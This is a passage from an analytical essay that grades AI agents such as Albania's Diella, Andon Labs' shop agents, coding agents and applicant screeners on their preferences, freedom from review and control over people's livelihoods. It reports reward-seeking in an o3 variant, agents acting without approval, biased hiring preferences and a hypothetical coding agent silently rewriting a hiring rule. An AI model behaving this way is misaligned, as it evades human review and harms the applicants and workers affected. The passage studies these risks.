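The shops are struggling. Andon Market had still not made a profit by August 2026. In Stockholm, most days bring fewer than ten purchases, and running Mona often costs as much as the café takes in that day, or more (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). These poor finances limit how many people such agents employ. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs is opening up its platform. Other operators may protect their staff less carefully than a lab that expects its agents to fail.

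### Diella

Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* that Albania's state information technology agency built Diella as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the government then made it a minister. From September 2025, its task as minister was to fight corruption in public procurement. An agent that decided which companies won a country's public contracts would have real power over their owners and workers.

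But a ministerial title doesn't establish that Diella decides anything. The presidential decree of September 2025 made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for Diella's creation and operation, so it has a human superior. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that a year later he told the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, and spoke of an "instrument" of artificial intelligence. A politician might call a powerful agent an instrument to avoid alarming people, or a chatbot a minister to impress them, so neither word should affect the grades.

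The grades depend on who decides which company wins a contract. If officials pick the winner and Diella announces it, the officials hold the power. If Diella applies published criteria mechanically, the power belongs to whoever wrote the criteria. But if Diella decides which bid offers "the best value" and nobody can overturn the result in time, it is a gatekeeper with discretion. The only fair grade is "unknown" until an assessor has records of actual tenders showing what Diella recommended, who signed the decision, and how often the decision differed from the recommendation.

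Diella's first year has given Albanians reason to look at the people behind it. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed it is under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* says the investigation also covers alleged collaboration with a criminal group. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

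An investigation into the agency's tenders doesn't establish that anyone misused Diella. But whoever maintains a system like this can usually change its prompt or its model. If the people maintaining Diella were corrupt, bidders would have to fear them, and those people could use a virtual minister with no interests of its own to hide their influence.

### Mistakes in combining the evidence

OpenClaw keeps files between sessions and can wake itself up, a version of o3 learned to seek reward, Claude Code runs commands without waiting for approval, and pymetrics screened applicants for 156 employers. No single system does all of these things, though an article that mentions them together may give the impression that one does.

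Evidence about one agent's preferences can sometimes apply to another agent that uses the same model, as long as someone checks that the preference persists under the new prompt. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A preference in the weights of one of these models could turn up in a chatbot, a coding agent and a hiring tool. Evidence about review and control can't be reused in this way, because these depend on how each operator uses its agent.

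Titles and advertisements can make a system sound more or less powerful than it is. According to Fortune (2026), Petersson describes his lab's businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", but people decided whether to act on Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker. In Project Vend, after a muddled vote on what to call the AI manager, Claudius announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project gave the post back to Seymour Cash. A vendor makes its system sound weaker than it is when it calls a ranking a "recommendation" but employers never look beyond that ranking.

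Staufer and colleagues use "autonomous" only for automation that runs without a person involved, and say explicitly that they don't mean independent volition. A high autonomy level therefore belongs under freedom from review, and also treating it as evidence of a will would count the same fact twice.

Laboratory results can mislead in a similar way. The version of o3 that learned to seek reward had no safety training, so we can't assume that a product built on o3 would also seek it. We also can't assume the product is safe because a test found no problems. Luna's shop was real but resembled a laboratory, because its staff had guaranteed pay and a lab ready to step in. Luna's mild record as a boss is therefore weak evidence of how a similar agent would treat workers if its operator wanted to cut costs.

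Agents' accounts of themselves need the same caution. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent says it runs a shop because this "teaches me things pure computation can't". If Luna really ran the shop to learn, it would have an aim other than profit. The lab could test this by offering Luna a choice between a dull product that sells and an unfamiliar one that doesn't, and seeing which it orders.

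### Changing one feature at a time

A system's combined grade can rise only if its lowest grade does. The next table therefore shows, for each system, one feature raised to "present" and how many others would still have to rise before the combined grade was "present" too.

| System | Feature to change | Combined grade afterwards | Further changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistant | Preferences | Partial, as before | Two: review and control |
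| Coding agent | Control | Partial | One: a will |
| Always-on personal agent | Control | Partial | Two: a will and review |
| Applicant screener | Preferences | Partial | One: control |
| Shop-running agent | Freedom from review | Partial | Two: a will and control |

Diella is missing because we can't say which grade is its lowest.

No single change would move any of the five to "present". The assistant has the highest grade today, but the coding agent and the screener are closer to "present" because each needs only two changes. Some changes are more likely than others. An operator can give an agent more control or review it less at any time, but nobody knows how to deliberately give an agent a will, and few firms would want to.

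A firm could give a coding agent control over people's jobs without thinking of this as a hiring decision. Suppose the staffing firm replaces Robin with a fixed formula and asks a coding agent to maintain it. The agent rewrites the part that handles gaps in employment, and nobody reads the change. The formula has no will, and the agent never sees Dana's application, yet she may lose her place because of how the agent chose to write the rule. That choice would also keep affecting applicants long after the agent's session ended.

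An employer could easily give the screener discretion by replacing its classifier with a language model and telling it to "pick good people". The model might also have the preference against older applicants that researchers found in several models. If it dropped that preference when the employer objected, the preference grade would be "partial", which would be enough to raise the combined grade to "partial". A grade of "present" would require the preference to persist despite the objection.

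The shop agent's lowest grade depends on Andon Labs' restraint. The lab, or another operator using its platform, could let an agent send dismissal letters itself. Workers would then depend on the law for protection. *From Hire to Fire*, an article from the University of Miami's business law review, notes that dismissals by AI can lead to claims for wrongful termination. A worker who could bring such a claim quickly and cheaply would have an external check, even if no manager read the letter.

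The scale is too coarse for the consumer assistant. If the assistant had a preference that no instruction could remove, its combined grade would still be "partial". But if all its copies had that preference, their many small powers would begin to look like one large power. An assessor should treat that as a serious change despite the unchanged grade.

None of the six is graded "present" for either feature that bears on a will, so none is known to combine an aim of its own with freedom from review. None is graded "present" for control over something people need, either. The closest case to this combination would be a language model that screened job applicants for most employers in a city, with nobody rereading its rejections, and had a dislike of career breaks that its operators couldn't remove. Firms could arrange everything except the dislike with products they can already buy.
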